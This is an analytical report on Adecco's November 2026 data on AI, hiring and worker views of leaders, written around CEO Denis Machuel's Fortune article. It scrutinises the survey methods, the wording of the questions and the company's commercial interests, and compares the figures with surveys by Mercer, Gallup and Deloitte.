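# Adecco's November 2026 data on AI, hiring and how workers see their leaders

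## The article by Adecco's chief executive and the company behind the data

The Adecco Group is a staffing company based in Zurich. It finds temporary and permanent workers for employers, and also sells training, career advice and technology consulting. On 19 November 2026 its chief executive, Denis Machuel, published an article in the American business magazine Fortune about what artificial intelligence is doing to jobs and how company leaders should respond. In *Adecco CEO*, Machuel (2026) argues that AI has to be introduced at work "with people and not to people", and calls this the leadership test of the current generation. He supports the argument mostly with data his own company collected.

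The piece is a signed opinion article, which Fortune's author page, *Denis Machuel*, lists under "Commentary". A note above the text names Adecco as the source of the survey research and the placement data. Machuel runs the company that produced the figures he interprets, and he has a commercial interest in the subject.

### The steps of the argument

Machuel opens with a survey finding that only 19% of workers say their leaders are empathetic to the effects of change. He then argues that AI is reshaping work but has not caused employment to collapse. Employment rates in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, are near record highs, and large-scale job losses from AI have not appeared.

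Adecco had published figures on this in July, in a press release for a white paper that it commissioned and produced with the advisory firm Altermind. Adecco Group's *AI is redesigning work* (2026) gives an employment rate of 72.1% and an unemployment rate of 4.9% across the OECD. These population-wide averages rule out a general collapse in employment so far, but they would hardly change if software companies stopped hiring 23-year-olds, because such jobs are a very small share of all employment.

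Machuel concedes that there is "real pressure" on entry-level hiring for AI-exposed office jobs, above all in customer service and software. Adecco's placements show a small fall there and a large rise in demand for highly skilled office workers.

An AI-exposed job is one with many tasks that current AI can do or speed up. A customer-service worker who answers typed questions all day has a highly exposed job, while a roofer does not. Adecco Group's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the share of jobs worldwide exposed to AI-driven change at 40%. Those jobs will not necessarily disappear. An employer might cut staff, keep everyone and serve more customers, or find that hard questions take up the time saved on easy ones.

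Entry-level work is work suited to people with little or no experience. Some researchers define it by the grade of the job and others by the age of the worker, often 22 to 25. A 45-year-old who retrains as a programmer counts as entry-level by grade but not by age, so two studies can reach different results about entry-level hiring and both be correct.

Machuel then argues that buying AI tools is easy, and that companies profit when they redesign work, meaning that they change which tasks a job contains, who or what does them, and in what order. He cites steam power, electricity and computing as precedents, but the clearest example comes from Adecco's own recruiters, whom he described in *Is the Jobpocalypse Real?*, a podcast episode from the consultancy Bain. A recruiter might once have made 100 calls as a first approach to candidates. Now AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several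 steps with limited human direction, make the first contact and the first selection, and the recruiter phones the ten people who remain. Recruiters helped decide which steps to hand over, and they still judge the behaviour and soft skills that a CV does not show.

Adecco is spreading this kind of arrangement through the company. In September Adecco Group (2026) announced that it would roll out Agentforce Coworker, an agent product from the software company Salesforce, in more than 40 countries. In an interview the next month (Netzwoche's *Adecco-CEO*, 2026), Machuel said he did not expect a smaller workforce despite the automation. Adecco calls planning work across people, AI agents and other automation "hybrid workforce orchestration", and in the Fortune article Machuel presents it as the discipline companies now need.

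Machuel argues that workers are not ready. He cites an estimate from the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, that 59 out of every 100 workers will need training by 2030. Employers could train 29 of them in their current roles and move 19 to other work, while 11 risk missing out on training. In Adecco's survey, three quarters of workers use AI on the job, but completion of formal training fell by 10 percentage points in a year. Only about a fifth of workers feel that anyone takes their concerns about new technology seriously. Machuel calls this the leadership bottleneck and concludes that leaders will decide how much companies get out of AI.

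The survey cannot support that last step. Workers' answers can show that many of them feel ignored, but not that this is what keeps companies from benefiting from AI. The tools, the data or the company's procedures might be at fault instead. Machuel himself has pointed to procedures. He told Bain that agents do not work on "messy processes", and Netzwoche took its headline from his remark that a company must first put its processes in order. If tidying up processes also counts as leadership, the word covers nearly everything a company does, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim.

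### Answers from workers and records of hires

Machuel switches between two sets of data that measure different things. One is Global Workforce of the Future, Adecco's yearly online survey of workers. For the 2026 edition, the seventh, Adecco surveyed 40,500 people in 36 countries. Respondents describe their own working lives, including whether they use AI, whether they have had training, and what they think of the people in charge. Their answers are useful for judging whether workers feel prepared, but they are poor evidence of whether companies are hiring less, since someone with a job knows little about vacancies elsewhere that never opened.

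The other data comes from Adecco's own business. A placement is one worker put into one job, temporary or permanent, by a staffing company. A company that bills for placements has good reason to count them, and the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or mood. Machuel draws on placements in 23 markets over nine months. The weakness is that Adecco can count only the hiring it handles itself, so its placements can change when overall hiring doesn't. They fall if an employer drops its agencies and recruits through its own website, and they rise if Adecco wins a client from a rival. Adecco reports that it has been gaining on its rivals in Adecco Group's *Q4 & Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), which puts its revenue growth for the year 2.45 percentage points ahead of its key competitors.

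One figure in the article may come from neither body of data. In a passage about Adecco's "latest research", Machuel writes that only 36% of organisations explain to employees how AI creates opportunity for them. In a separate Adecco study, *Global study finds widening gap between AI ambition and workforce readiness*, 36% say their talent strategy clearly demonstrates that AI will create opportunities for employees. The number and wording are so similar that Machuel's figure probably came from that study. If so, it most likely reflects what business leaders, not workers, say about their own companies.

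### How a staffing company earns its money

Adecco's main business is temporary work, which it calls flexible placement. Normally the agency employs the worker, pays the wages and social charges, and bills the client at a higher rate. In a permanent placement, the worker joins the client's payroll and the agency collects a one-off fee, commonly a share of the first year's salary.

Adecco Group reported revenue of €23,082 million and gross profit of €4,422 million for 2025, so about €19 of every €100 it billed remained after the direct cost of the work, which is mostly pay. After offices, recruiters, interest and tax, net income was €295 million, a little over €1 in every €100. A company with margins this thin depends on volume, so a change in hiring affects it quickly.

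The group consists of three businesses. The margin in the table is operating profit before one-off costs and amortisation, as a share of revenue.

| Business | What it sells | Revenue in 2025 | Margin in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adecco | Temporary and permanent staffing, outsourcing | €18.5 billion | 3.5% |
| Akkodis | Engineering and IT consulting, including AI | €3.3 billion | 4.1% |
| LHH | Help for laid-off workers in finding new jobs, coaching, training, professional recruitment | €1.3 billion | 8.9% |

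The *Annual Report 2025* attributes 54% of Adecco's gross profit to flexible placement, 22% to outsourcing, consulting and similar work, 12% to permanent placement, 8% to career transition (the service for people who have lost their jobs) and 4% to training. On an average day in 2025, Adecco had about 441,000 people in flexible jobs, excluding joint ventures. It placed about 155,000 people in permanent jobs over the year.

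Business has picked up since. A week before the Fortune article, Adecco Group (2026) reported organic third-quarter revenue growth of 3.7%, which excludes acquisitions and currency swings. EconoTimes' *Adecco Group Net Income Rises 27% as It Targets €75 Million* (2026) gives revenue of €5,998 million and net income of €113 million, up from €89 million a year earlier. The shares were up almost 16% at their peak that day, according to trend.at's *Adecco sieht Lichtblicke auf Markt für Arbeitsvermittlung* (2026), and Machuel spoke of a return to growth in permanent placement. Growth at a staffing company fits his view that work is not disappearing, but it is weak support because one company can grow by taking business from others.

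### What Adecco stands to gain

Machuel's remedy closely resembles Adecco's own services. On its website, Adecco Group offers AI literacy courses, reskilling, career transition and advice on workforce planning, and places hybrid workforce orchestration "at the heart" of its work for clients. Machuel called orchestration "exactly our mission" in the July release. Adecco also has a joint venture with Salesforce, r.Potential, which advises executives on reorganising their workforce around AI agents. Two weeks after the Fortune article, Akkodis, the group's consulting arm, published a study that makes the same recommendation. *Enterprises are not engineered for the next wave of AI* (2026) points to "an urgent need to redesign workflows". Adecco tells shareholders in its *Annual Report 2025* that AI-driven transformation "increases demand" for its role redesign and re-skilling services.

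Training is a small business for Adecco, and revenue from it fell by 10% in 2025 on an organic basis. The company has more to gain from changing its mix of businesses. LHH earns more than twice the margin of the staffing business, and board chair Jean-Christophe Deslarzes told shareholders that building up Akkodis and LHH makes the group less cyclical and more profitable. EconoTimes reports that Adecco plans to regroup its activities as Workforce Solutions, Talent Transformation Solutions and Technology Solutions from January 2027. That plan looks much better if employers come to believe that AI brings returns only after redesign and retraining.

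The reassuring half of the argument also serves Adecco, which earns two thirds of its gross profit from placing people in jobs. Investors who expected AI to eliminate many office jobs would have little reason to hold its shares. Machuel told Bain that r.Potential grew out of a "kill-the-company" workshop, which he opened with the thought that AI might destroy Adecco. In the same interview he called the idea of a job apocalypse "absolute nonsense" and cited Adecco's career-transition work, where only 1.4% of the people in layoff plans said that AI had replaced them. That figure offers limited reassurance, because people who lose their jobs often do not know why, and a count of layoffs leaves out people who were never hired.

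Some of Adecco's interests conflict, however. LHH earns more when companies lay people off, so a wave of AI layoffs would bring it business, yet Machuel plays such layoffs down. He also published the fall in entry-level placements, which someone more intent on selling would have left out, although a modest fall does help to sell retraining. He says openly in the article that Adecco provides training, upskilling and redeployment services, and gives this as a reason to trust its view of how people change jobs. That reason is fair up to a point, since few organisations see so many people change jobs.

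The company's interest probably affects which results it releases and how it words them. Adecco holds the records, and outsiders cannot look up the results it kept back. In its press release on the survey, issued on the day of the article, Adecco Group (2026) stated that training, worker involvement and human-centred leadership "determine success of AI adoption". The news site EconoTimes, in its account of the same survey, *The Adecco Group Survey Links Job Redesign to AI Adaptability* (2026), cautions that the findings do not establish what caused the differences between workers.

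Some of the company's other figures also need a second look. The July release gives two values for the share of American firms that have built AI into their core workflows at scale, 18% in the summary and fewer than one in ten in the text, which looks more like carelessness than slant. Adecco also aims to have AI agents support more than half of its staffing revenue by the end of 2026. Machuel told Bain that the company counts the revenue from any process in which agents take part, so a placement seems to count in full even if an agent only made the first call.

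## What Adecco's survey of 40,500 workers asked and found

The 40,500 respondents to Adecco's 2026 survey answered online, in local languages, in June and July 2026. EconoTimes reports that they came from 21 industries, but according to Europa Press' *El uso de agentes de IA en el trabajo en España* (2026), 80% had office jobs (professional, administrative, managerial or analytical). It makes sense to ask office workers about AI because they hold most of the exposed jobs, but the "workers" in Machuel's article are mostly office workers.

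Searches in early December 2026 found no public copy of the full report. Neither Machuel's article nor the press accounts of the survey give the sampling method or the exact question behind the 19%, so readers have to interpret the number from paraphrases and earlier editions.

### The sample and its errors

Adecco Group's 2024 edition, *Working Through Change*, is the best guide to how the company recruits survey respondents. It describes an online questionnaire that 35,000 workers in 27 countries filled in themselves, in 20 minutes on average. There were 2,000 respondents each from Australia and China, 1,000 each from Argentina, Brazil and Portugal, 500 from Belgium and 385 from Denmark.

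Sample sizes this round are almost certainly targets. A polling company accepts respondents until it reaches its target, such as 1,000 in Brazil, and usually sets smaller targets within that number by age and sex. This produces a quota sample, whose respondents are not chosen at random. Denmark's 385 is probably a target too, because it is the smallest random sample that keeps the margin of error within 5 percentage points.

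Adecco called the 2024 data representative and attached a 95% confidence level to it. That language belongs to a probability sample, where the researcher draws people at random and can therefore calculate how far chance may have pushed the result. For a random sample the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of people who responded. With p at 0.19 and n at 40,500, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points. For a country with 500 respondents it would be about 3.4 points.

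The formula still gives a minimum margin of error. Europa Press reports that 14% of the 2,089 respondents in Spain called their leaders empathetic. In Switzerland, 15% of 1,022 did, according to ICTjournal's *Les agents IA gagnent du terrain dans le monde du travail* (2026). The margins would be 1.5 points for Spain and 2.2 for Switzerland, so the difference between the two countries could be due to chance. Both figures are further below the global 19% than chance would easily explain.

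Chance is a small part of the problem, though. Online surveys mostly draw on panels of people who have signed up to answer questions for small payments, and Adecco's respondents probably came from panels like these. Quotas can make such a group resemble the workforce in age and sex, but they don't correct for traits without a quota, such as how much a person likes new software or resents the boss.

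Suppose 25% of all workers would call their leaders empathetic, but those workers are 30% less likely than others to complete a long questionnaire about work. The survey would then show 19%, whether it had 40,500 respondents or four million, because a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. The bias could just as well run the other way, if unhappy workers are less likely to respond.

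Language is another source of error. The word for "empathetic" is common in some languages and slightly bookish in others, and Switzerland alone has three main languages. Response habits also vary by country. Respondents in some countries readily agree with almost any statement, while those in others tend to choose the middle of the scale, a problem survey researchers have struggled with for decades. Spain's score of 14%, compared with 19% worldwide, may therefore reflect either less empathetic leaders or respondents who are harder to please.

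A global figure also depends on how much weight each country gets. About half of the 2024 respondents came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and fewer than a quarter from Asia and the Pacific, where more than half of the world's workers live. If Adecco averaged everyone's answers equally, Australia counted roughly fifty times as much as China relative to the size of its workforce. Adecco may have weighted the answers to correct for this, but the accounts of the 2026 survey don't mention it.

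So the 19% is best read as about a fifth of the people who took this survey. The formula's decimals are much too precise for this figure.

### From "empathetic" to "get AI's toll"

Fortune's headline is "Only 19% of workers think their bosses get AI's toll". In the article, Machuel writes that 19% of workers say their leaders are empathetic to the effects of change, which is a different finding. He may not have written the headline, since editors usually do.

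The headline substitutes AI for change in general. Change at work can also mean a merger, a new boss, or an order to return to the office five days a week. A worker whose employer has just closed the local branch might call the leaders unfeeling without thinking about AI. But much of the questionnaire is about AI, and someone who has just answered those questions will probably have AI in mind when asked about change. This substitution may therefore be fairly harmless, depending on where Adecco put the question.

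The step from empathy to understanding is harder to defend, because a leader can have one without the other. A finance director who has worked out how many clerks a new system can replace understands AI's toll but may not be troubled by it, while a kind office manager may not know what the software is about to do to the team. Workers asked about empathy would rate the finance director poorly, and that rating then appears in the headline as a failure to understand.

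In Europa Press's fuller paraphrase, the item says that leaders show empathy and take into account how changes affect the staff. If respondents read something close to that, the headline is a little less wrong, because leaders can't take account of effects they haven't noticed. But workers could also answer "no" because they think their leaders know the effects and ignore them, so the share who think their leaders understand what is happening is probably higher than 19%. The fuller wording also asks about two things at once, so workers whose leaders show empathy but don't consider the effects of changes would have no good answer.

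"Toll" is a further addition. Effects can be welcome, and some of Adecco's respondents presumably like what AI has done to their jobs.

Journalists elsewhere made the same mistake. ICTjournal, a Swiss technology magazine, correctly reports in the body of its article that 15% of Swiss respondents find their managers empathetic about the consequences of change. But in the summary at the top, it reports a complaint that superiors don't sufficiently understand those consequences. The mistake seems easy to make, perhaps because a lack of understanding sounds like the obvious reason for a lack of empathy.

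It is also unclear which leaders the respondents had in mind. An employee of a large bank could take "leaders" to mean the board or their team's manager. The Spanish paraphrase suggests the people in charge of the organisation, while Fortune's "bosses" suggests someone much closer to the employee. Many people like their own manager but distrust senior management, so the wording could change the result considerably.

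Adecco has asked about leaders' understanding of AI before. For the 2024 edition, Adecco Group's *Working Through Change*, it asked workers whether their leaders had enough AI skills to understand the risks. That question is closer to the headline than the empathy item is. LHH's *Humanity at work*, which covers the 2025 edition, reports rising confidence in leaders' AI literacy. Leaders can know the technology without knowing what it does to staff, but AI literacy is the closest thing to "getting it" that Adecco has measured.

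No empathy figure from 2024 or 2025 turned up. The press accounts compare agent use and training with the year before, but not empathy, which suggests that the question is new or that Adecco has changed it. Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether AI has anything to do with the 19%, since about a fifth of workers may have called their leaders empathetic in 2019 too.

### What the other 81% may have answered

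The 19% figure is not enough to conclude that the other four in five workers think their leaders lack empathy, because its meaning depends on which answers people could choose from. Machuel doesn't draw that conclusion either.

Adecco may have used a scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Pollsters usually report the share who chose either of the two positive answers, but sometimes they count only the most positive one. In either case, the remaining 81% would include everyone who chose "neither agree nor disagree". Hypothetically, 19% might agree, 50% might have no strong view and 31% might disagree. The problem at a company with those results would be that its leaders make little impression, not that most staff consider them heartless.

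Adecco may instead have asked respondents to pick the descriptions that best fit their leaders from a list. A low score would then be almost inevitable. Someone who chose "honest" and "competent" might also consider their leaders empathetic. If the list had twelve descriptions and each person could choose two, the average description would get 17%, slightly below empathy's 19%.

In the same survey, 39% of workers feel supported by their manager to adapt. If Adecco asked everyone both questions, at least 20% of workers feel that support but are among the 81% who did not describe their leaders as empathetic.

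Machuel also writes that 21% feel that "concerns about new technologies are taken seriously". This supports his argument better than the 19% does, because the statement mentions technology and describes something leaders do. But a worker without any concerns has no obvious way to answer, and may well leave the box empty and be counted among the 79%.

All three results are low, and Machuel has some reason to think that many workers go through these changes without much attention from their leaders. It is unclear how many, because the results are poor if the questions used an agreement scale with a neutral middle, but may be quite ordinary if workers chose answers from a list.

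The 39% for manager support is separate from the figure two paragraphs earlier in the article, where Machuel writes that only 39% of organisations involve workers directly in job redesign. That earlier figure and the 36% for organisations that explain how AI creates opportunity both appear, in nearly the same wording, in the Adecco Group's May 2026 survey of 2,000 senior executives, so both almost certainly come from executives.

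The survey also contains more direct evidence of strain on workers than the empathy item. According to Europa Press, 82% of respondents who said they perform at their best reported that their company is setting new productivity targets tied to the use of AI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, people in this group were more than twice as likely as others to have felt more stress over the past year. ICTjournal reports that 36% of the group in Switzerland had felt more stress.

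Europa Press gives no figure for AI targets among workers who don't perform at their best, so the 82% might be typical of all workers. People also rated their own performance, and stress could partly explain the high ratings, since people under heavy pressure may be more inclined to say they are giving everything they have.

When Adecco asked why people might change jobs, work-life balance came first, followed by flexible hours and remote work, with salary fourth. Europa Press adds that in Europe, the Middle East and Africa the main reasons were a lack of career prospects and better opportunities elsewhere. Adecco's announcement did not give the percentages. AI is not among the leading reasons in either account, although a worker who sees no future in a job may be thinking of AI without naming it.

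### Comparing the editions

Adecco has run the survey every year since 2020, and the sample has grown with each edition since 2023. The 2023 edition covered more than 30,000 employees in 23 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *A majority of workers want AI training from their companies* (2024). For the 2025 edition, Adecco Group's *How workers are actually using AI* gives 30 markets, while Adecco's press release gives 31 countries, as does BetaNews' *AI delivers time gains but people are still key to productivity*.

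| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 35,000 | 37,500 | 40,500 |
| Countries | 27 | 30 or 31 | 36 |
| Use AI agents at work | – | 64% | 74% |
| Have had AI training | – | 77% | 67% |
| Nothing holds them back from using AI | 19% | 71% | – |
| "Future-ready" | 11% | 37% | – |

Chance can't explain any of these changes, since even a one-point difference would be larger than the random error in samples of this size. A changing mix of countries could explain only part of them. Suppose five countries joined the 31 of 2025, none left, and all supplied the same number of respondents. If agent use had stayed at 64% in the old countries and everyone in the new ones used agents, the average would have reached only 69%. The training figure in the new countries would have had to be about 5% to pull the average down from 77% to 67%, which is hard to believe. The remaining explanations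 are that workers' situations changed or that the questions did.

#### Use of AI agents

Sources differ on whether the rise from 64% to 74% refers to workers using AI in general or AI agents. Machuel writes that three quarters of workers now "use AI at work". EconoTimes, ICTjournal and Europa Press give the figures for AI agents, which Europa Press describes as tools that carry out tasks autonomously. In Spain the share rose from 70% to 91%. *El 91% de los trabajadores españoles utiliza la inteligencia artificial* (Quintanilla, 2026) reports this as habitual use of AI, and the article's summary ranks Spain third in the world for companies that have introduced AI, although Adecco surveyed workers rather than companies, and in 36 countries.

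The figures almost certainly refer to agents, since three outlets report the same two numbers for agents. If so, Machuel's version is true but imprecise. Everyone who uses an agent uses AI, so the share using AI of any kind must be at least 74% and is probably higher.

Some respondents were probably not thinking of agents. Europa Press reports that 96% of those in the United States said they use AI agents at work. If 80% of the American sample are office workers, as in the survey as a whole, then at least four in five of the Americans in other jobs must use agents, even if every office worker does. That seems too high for jobs such as cooking and bricklaying. More likely, many people count any chatbot as an agent, and an online panel includes few people who avoid such tools.

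The 2025 edition supports the same conclusion. Supposedly, 64% of workers already used agents, but UNLEASH (2025), a news site for personnel managers, reports that 55% expected their employer to bring agents into their workflow within the next 12 months. These shares total 119%, so at least 19% of workers must have given both answers. Some may have been using their own agents while waiting for the company's. Others probably had different things in mind for the two questions.

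The increase is easier to believe than the level, because AI products became much more capable between the two surveys, and the comparison is still informative if people misunderstood the word in the same way both times. But Switzerland's figure rose from 47% to 71% in a year, and some of that jump may come from people starting to call familiar tools by a fashionable name.

#### Training

The fall in training matters more to Machuel, who calls the combination of rising use and falling training a "striking contradiction". He refers to "formal training completion", while EconoTimes refers to participation in AI training and Europa Press to employees who say they have received it. These are different measures, and a half-hour video might count under one but not another.

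The fall is also odd because a worker who had completed AI training by the summer of 2025 had still completed it a year later. If Adecco asked whether people had ever had training, the share should rise or stay level, unless many trained workers left the workforce or the new sample differs from the old. If the question covered only the past 12 months, the share can easily fall. That would mean companies trained fewer people this year than last, perhaps because they had already trained so many. The share could also fall if people now expect more from training before they count it.

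The training percentages could also refer only to AI users, not to all workers. Europa Press's wording suggests otherwise, but this is worth checking because it changes what the drop means. If we count agent users as the AI users, 77% of 64% is 49% of all workers, and 67% of 74% is 50%. About half of the workforce would then have had training in both years, and the percentage would have dropped only because many new users hadn't been trained yet. Training would still lag behind use, which is Machuel's main concern, but employers would not have cut it.

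#### Workers with nothing to hold them back

The share of workers who say nothing holds them back from using AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 71% in 2025, a figure BetaNews calls "staggering". For both figures to be right, at least 52 in every 100 workers would have had to lose all their reservations about using AI within a year.

This is difficult to accept because Adecco Group's *AI adoption surges* (2025) reports that privacy concerns had climbed to 44%. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 15% of workers both worry about privacy and say that nothing holds them back. Plenty of people do worry about privacy and use the product anyway, but they could hardly have given both answers to a single question that listed possible obstacles and ended with "nothing holds me back" for those who had none.

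The 2024 question may well have been a list like that. Anyone who ticked even one small obstacle would have dropped out of the "nothing" group, so a share of 19% would not be surprising. If Adecco replaced the list in 2025 with a statement to agree or disagree with, the share would have risen sharply even if nobody had changed their mind. Confidence in AI probably did grow that year, but this comparison can't be used to measure by how much.

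#### "Future-ready" workers

Adecco classed 11% of workers as "future-ready" in 2024 and 37% in 2025. The label presumably combines answers to several questions, and the share of workers who qualify for a combined measure like that depends heavily on where Adecco sets the cutoff.

Before quoting the increase as progress, one would want to see both years calculated by the same rule, because a looser rule can raise the share even if no worker has learned anything. In an invented example, workers have to meet five criteria, and 64% meet each one, independently of the others. Then 11% meet all five. If the researchers accept anyone who meets at least four the next year, the share rises to 41%. Adecco may have kept the same definition in both years.

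The figures on skills also can't be compared directly between editions. In 2025, nearly three quarters of workers said that AI had already changed the skills they need or would soon do so. In 2026, 66% said that AI had changed the skills their job requires. Only the 2025 figure includes people who were still expecting the change, so the lower 2026 figure is not evidence of a decline.

Adecco's 2025 and 2026 figures on saved time can't be compared directly either. In 2025 workers reported saving an average of two hours a day with AI. The 2026 announcement contains no average in hours, only the statement that people with well-integrated AI save 20% more time than people without it. That difference would be 24 minutes if people without it save two hours, but only two minutes if they save ten minutes.

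## What other surveys of workers and executives found

Only Adecco seems to have asked workers whether their leaders are empathetic to the effects of change. The closest question comes from Mercer, an HR consulting firm, whose *As organizations race to adopt AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 62% of employees feel leaders underestimate AI's emotional and psychological impact.

### Mercer's 62% and its separate 19%

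Mercer surveyed nearly 12,000 people around the world in September and October 2025. They included 825 top executives and 1,650 HR leaders, according to *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years*, from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Mercer also surveyed investors, so at most about 9,500 respondents were employees.

The question fits Fortune's headline better than Adecco's own question does, because it is about AI and whether leaders understand how it affects people. If 62% think leaders underestimate the impact, up to 38% may think leaders judge it about right, twice the 19% in the headline. The true share is probably lower, because the 38% also includes people with no opinion and anyone who thinks leaders overestimate it.

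Both surveys' results could come from the same workforce. If 19% of workers thought well of their leaders, 19% had no view and 62% thought badly of them, then 19% would say their leaders are empathetic, as in Adecco's survey, and 62% would say their leaders underestimate the impact of AI, as in Mercer's. Neither figure includes the workers with no view, which makes leaders look worse in Adecco's survey and better in Mercer's.

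Some respondents' tendency to agree with almost any survey statement can't explain the difference. It raises agreement both with Adecco's statement, which praises leaders (19%), and with Mercer's, which criticises them (62%), so the two surveys would be further apart without it.

In Mercer's survey of 1,650 HR leaders, 19% said they consider AI's emotional and psychological impact in their plans for introducing digital technology. The match with Adecco's 19% is a coincidence and isn't evidence for either figure. HR leaders have little reason to make their own plans look careless, so Mercer's result is decent evidence that many companies leave the subject out of those plans, though some may deal with it elsewhere, for example in a wellbeing programme.

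Mercer's announcement recommends redesigning work, and Mercer sells advice on how to do that. Mercer's *Investors Say Companies Combining Human and AI Capabilities Gain a Competitive Advantage* (2026) also reports that only 44% of the employees surveyed say they are thriving at work, down from 66% in 2024 and lower than during the pandemic. Employees who are unhappy at work will probably agree with most criticisms of their leaders, whether or not AI is the reason.

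### Plans, managers and change

Gallup, the American polling company, asks narrower questions of a better sample. It recruits its panel at random, draws a random sample of panel members who work for an organisation in the United States, and weights the answers to match the population by age, sex, education and other traits. Because this is a probability sample, a margin of error is meaningful, although people can still decline to join the panel or to answer.

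According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 26% of US employees said in August 2026 that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. Gallup calls the rest a "strategy vacuum", which is a bit harsh, because only 49% said their organisation had integrated AI at all. A roofing company that doesn't use AI, for example, may have no plan to announce. If everyone who had heard a clear plan worked for an organisation with AI, about 53% of employees in such organisations had heard one, roughly twice the overall share. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since some employers announce plans before they start using AI.

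In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 36% of employees in organisations that had brought in AI strongly agreed that their manager supports the team's use of it. That figure excludes employees who agreed, but not strongly. Adecco's closest figure is the 39% of workers who feel supported by their manager to adapt, but Adecco has not said which answers it counted. If it included everyone who agreed, its respondents rate their managers considerably lower than Gallup's do.

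Supporting AI use is also different from supporting people. A sales manager who tells the team to use the new assistant on every call supports AI, but may not reassure someone who expects the assistant to take over their job. Gallup's question is good for predicting whether employees will use the software, but much less useful for judging Machuel's complaint that leaders pay too little attention to how change affects staff.

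Gallup's evidence on those effects is mixed. Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees from February. In organisations that had adopted AI, 27% said their workplace had changed in disruptive ways to a large or very large extent over the past year, compared with 17% elsewhere. But Meinen and Mulherin (2026), in *AI's Effect on Workplace Culture*, found that employees in organisations with AI were about as likely to think the culture had improved over the year (24%) as to think it had got worse (25%). Opinion was also evenly divided in organisations without AI, but more people there saw no change.

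AI seems to come with more change, but not a worse workplace on average. That average could hide harm, because a company where half the staff flourish and half are miserable would score as neutral. Fortune's word "toll" describes the experience of only some of these employees.

The consulting firm Deloitte asked about change more broadly in its yearly study of trends in managing people. Worldwide, 27% of respondents think organisations manage change, such as the introduction of new technology, effectively (Deloitte, 2026). In the UK, 18% do, based on 345 responses collected between July and December 2025. Even with a random sample, the UK figure would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The respondents included leaders and managers as well as workers, and people in charge of a change probably think it is going better than others do.

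The UK's 18% measures how competent employers are, not how kindly they treat workers, so it doesn't confirm Adecco's 19%. A company can move 500 people to new software smoothly and still treat them coldly.

Deloitte also asked about AI directly. In the UK, 34% of respondents said their organisation rarely evaluates the impact of AI on people, compared with 42% globally. Although British respondents were more critical than others of how organisations handle change, they were less critical of how their own organisation monitors AI's effects. This may be partly because people often judge institutions in general more harshly than the one they know. Either way, a survey about change in general is a poor guide to how leaders handle AI.

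### How wording changes the level of worry

The results of polls about losing work to AI depend heavily on the question asked. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) gives a Gallup result on obsolescence. *AI & Jobs* (2026), by the advocacy group TechEquity, cites a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans.

| Survey | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
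| Gallup, February 2026 (Kemp) | US employees | My job is very or somewhat likely to disappear within five years because of AI or automation | 18% |
| Gallup, published September 2026 (Saad) | US workers | I worry that technology could make my job obsolete | 27% |
| Mercer, September–October 2025 | Employees worldwide | I am concerned about losing my job because of AI | 40% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 (TechEquity) | Americans | AI will lead to fewer job opportunities | 70% |

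The surveys in this table asked different questions, so a journalist could accurately report either that fewer than one in five people expect AI to take their job or that seven in ten expect it to destroy work. The 18% predicted that they would lose their own job by a given deadline. People can worry about losing a job without expecting to lose it, and a payroll clerk who puts the risk at one in ten may well worry. The Quinnipiac question is about the whole country, so someone with a secure job can still expect AI to make life hard for the next generation.

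Some of the spread comes from differences in who was surveyed. Mercer's employees live in many countries, and Quinnipiac's respondents include people without jobs. But Gallup's two results both describe American workers in the same year and are still 9 points apart. If a small change of wording can shift a result that much, Adecco's 19% could have been 30% or 12% with a slightly different question about leaders.

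Changes over time are more reliable, as long as the pollster keeps the question the same. Gallup's 27% is up 7 points in a year. Mercer's figure rose from 28% in 2024 to 40%, and Quinnipiac's from 56% in April 2025 to 70%. All three organisations found worry growing quickly, even though they used different questions and samples. These increases are better evidence for Machuel's view that leaders have a problem to deal with than his 19%, which has no earlier figure to compare it with.

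### AI use in Adecco's panel and in Gallup's

Gallup's panel can also help check who answers Adecco's surveys. Gallup found in August that 53% of US employees use AI in their role at least a few times a year, compared with three quarters of workers worldwide in Machuel's article.

Gallup's American figure should be compared with Adecco's figure for the United States, which Europa Press gave as 96%, rather than with Adecco's global average. Adecco's survey took place only a month or two before Gallup's. The gap between the two American figures is 43 points, and it would probably be larger if the surveys had asked the same question, because Adecco asked about agents and Gallup asked about any AI.

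Differences in how often someone must use AI to be counted can't explain why Adecco's figure is higher than Gallup's. Someone who used a chatbot only twice in a year might already count among Gallup's 53%. The share falls to 32% for those who use AI at least a few times a week, and to 16% for daily users. Another study in which Gallup took part similarly found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). If Adecco set a stricter threshold than a few times a year, its figure should have been lower than Gallup's.

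The mix of jobs explains part of the gap, since four in five of Adecco's respondents worldwide had office jobs. Suppose half of all American employees work in offices, and 75% of them use AI, compared with 31% of other employees. The average is then 53%, the same as Gallup's figure. In a sample with 80% office workers, 66% would use AI, which accounts for 13 of the 43 points. Even if every office worker used AI and nobody else did, the share in such a sample would be only 80%.

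The rest most likely comes from who joins online panels and how broadly respondents interpret "AI agent". Even more surprisingly, Akkodis, Adecco's consulting arm, reports that 66% of workers use generative AI daily. Gallup found 44% daily use in the technology industry, the highest of any industry it measured. Akkodis may have surveyed people in especially technical jobs, but its figure clearly doesn't describe workers in general.

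For American workers, then, Gallup's numbers are more reliable, and Adecco's panel uses AI much more than the workforce does. Gallup finds that employees whose managers actively support AI are more likely to use it often, so Adecco's panel may include too many people with attentive managers. In that case, fewer than 19% of all workers would call their leaders empathetic. But heavy users may also work at companies that make major changes every few months, and resent it, so the true share could instead be higher.

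### Jobs lost to AI

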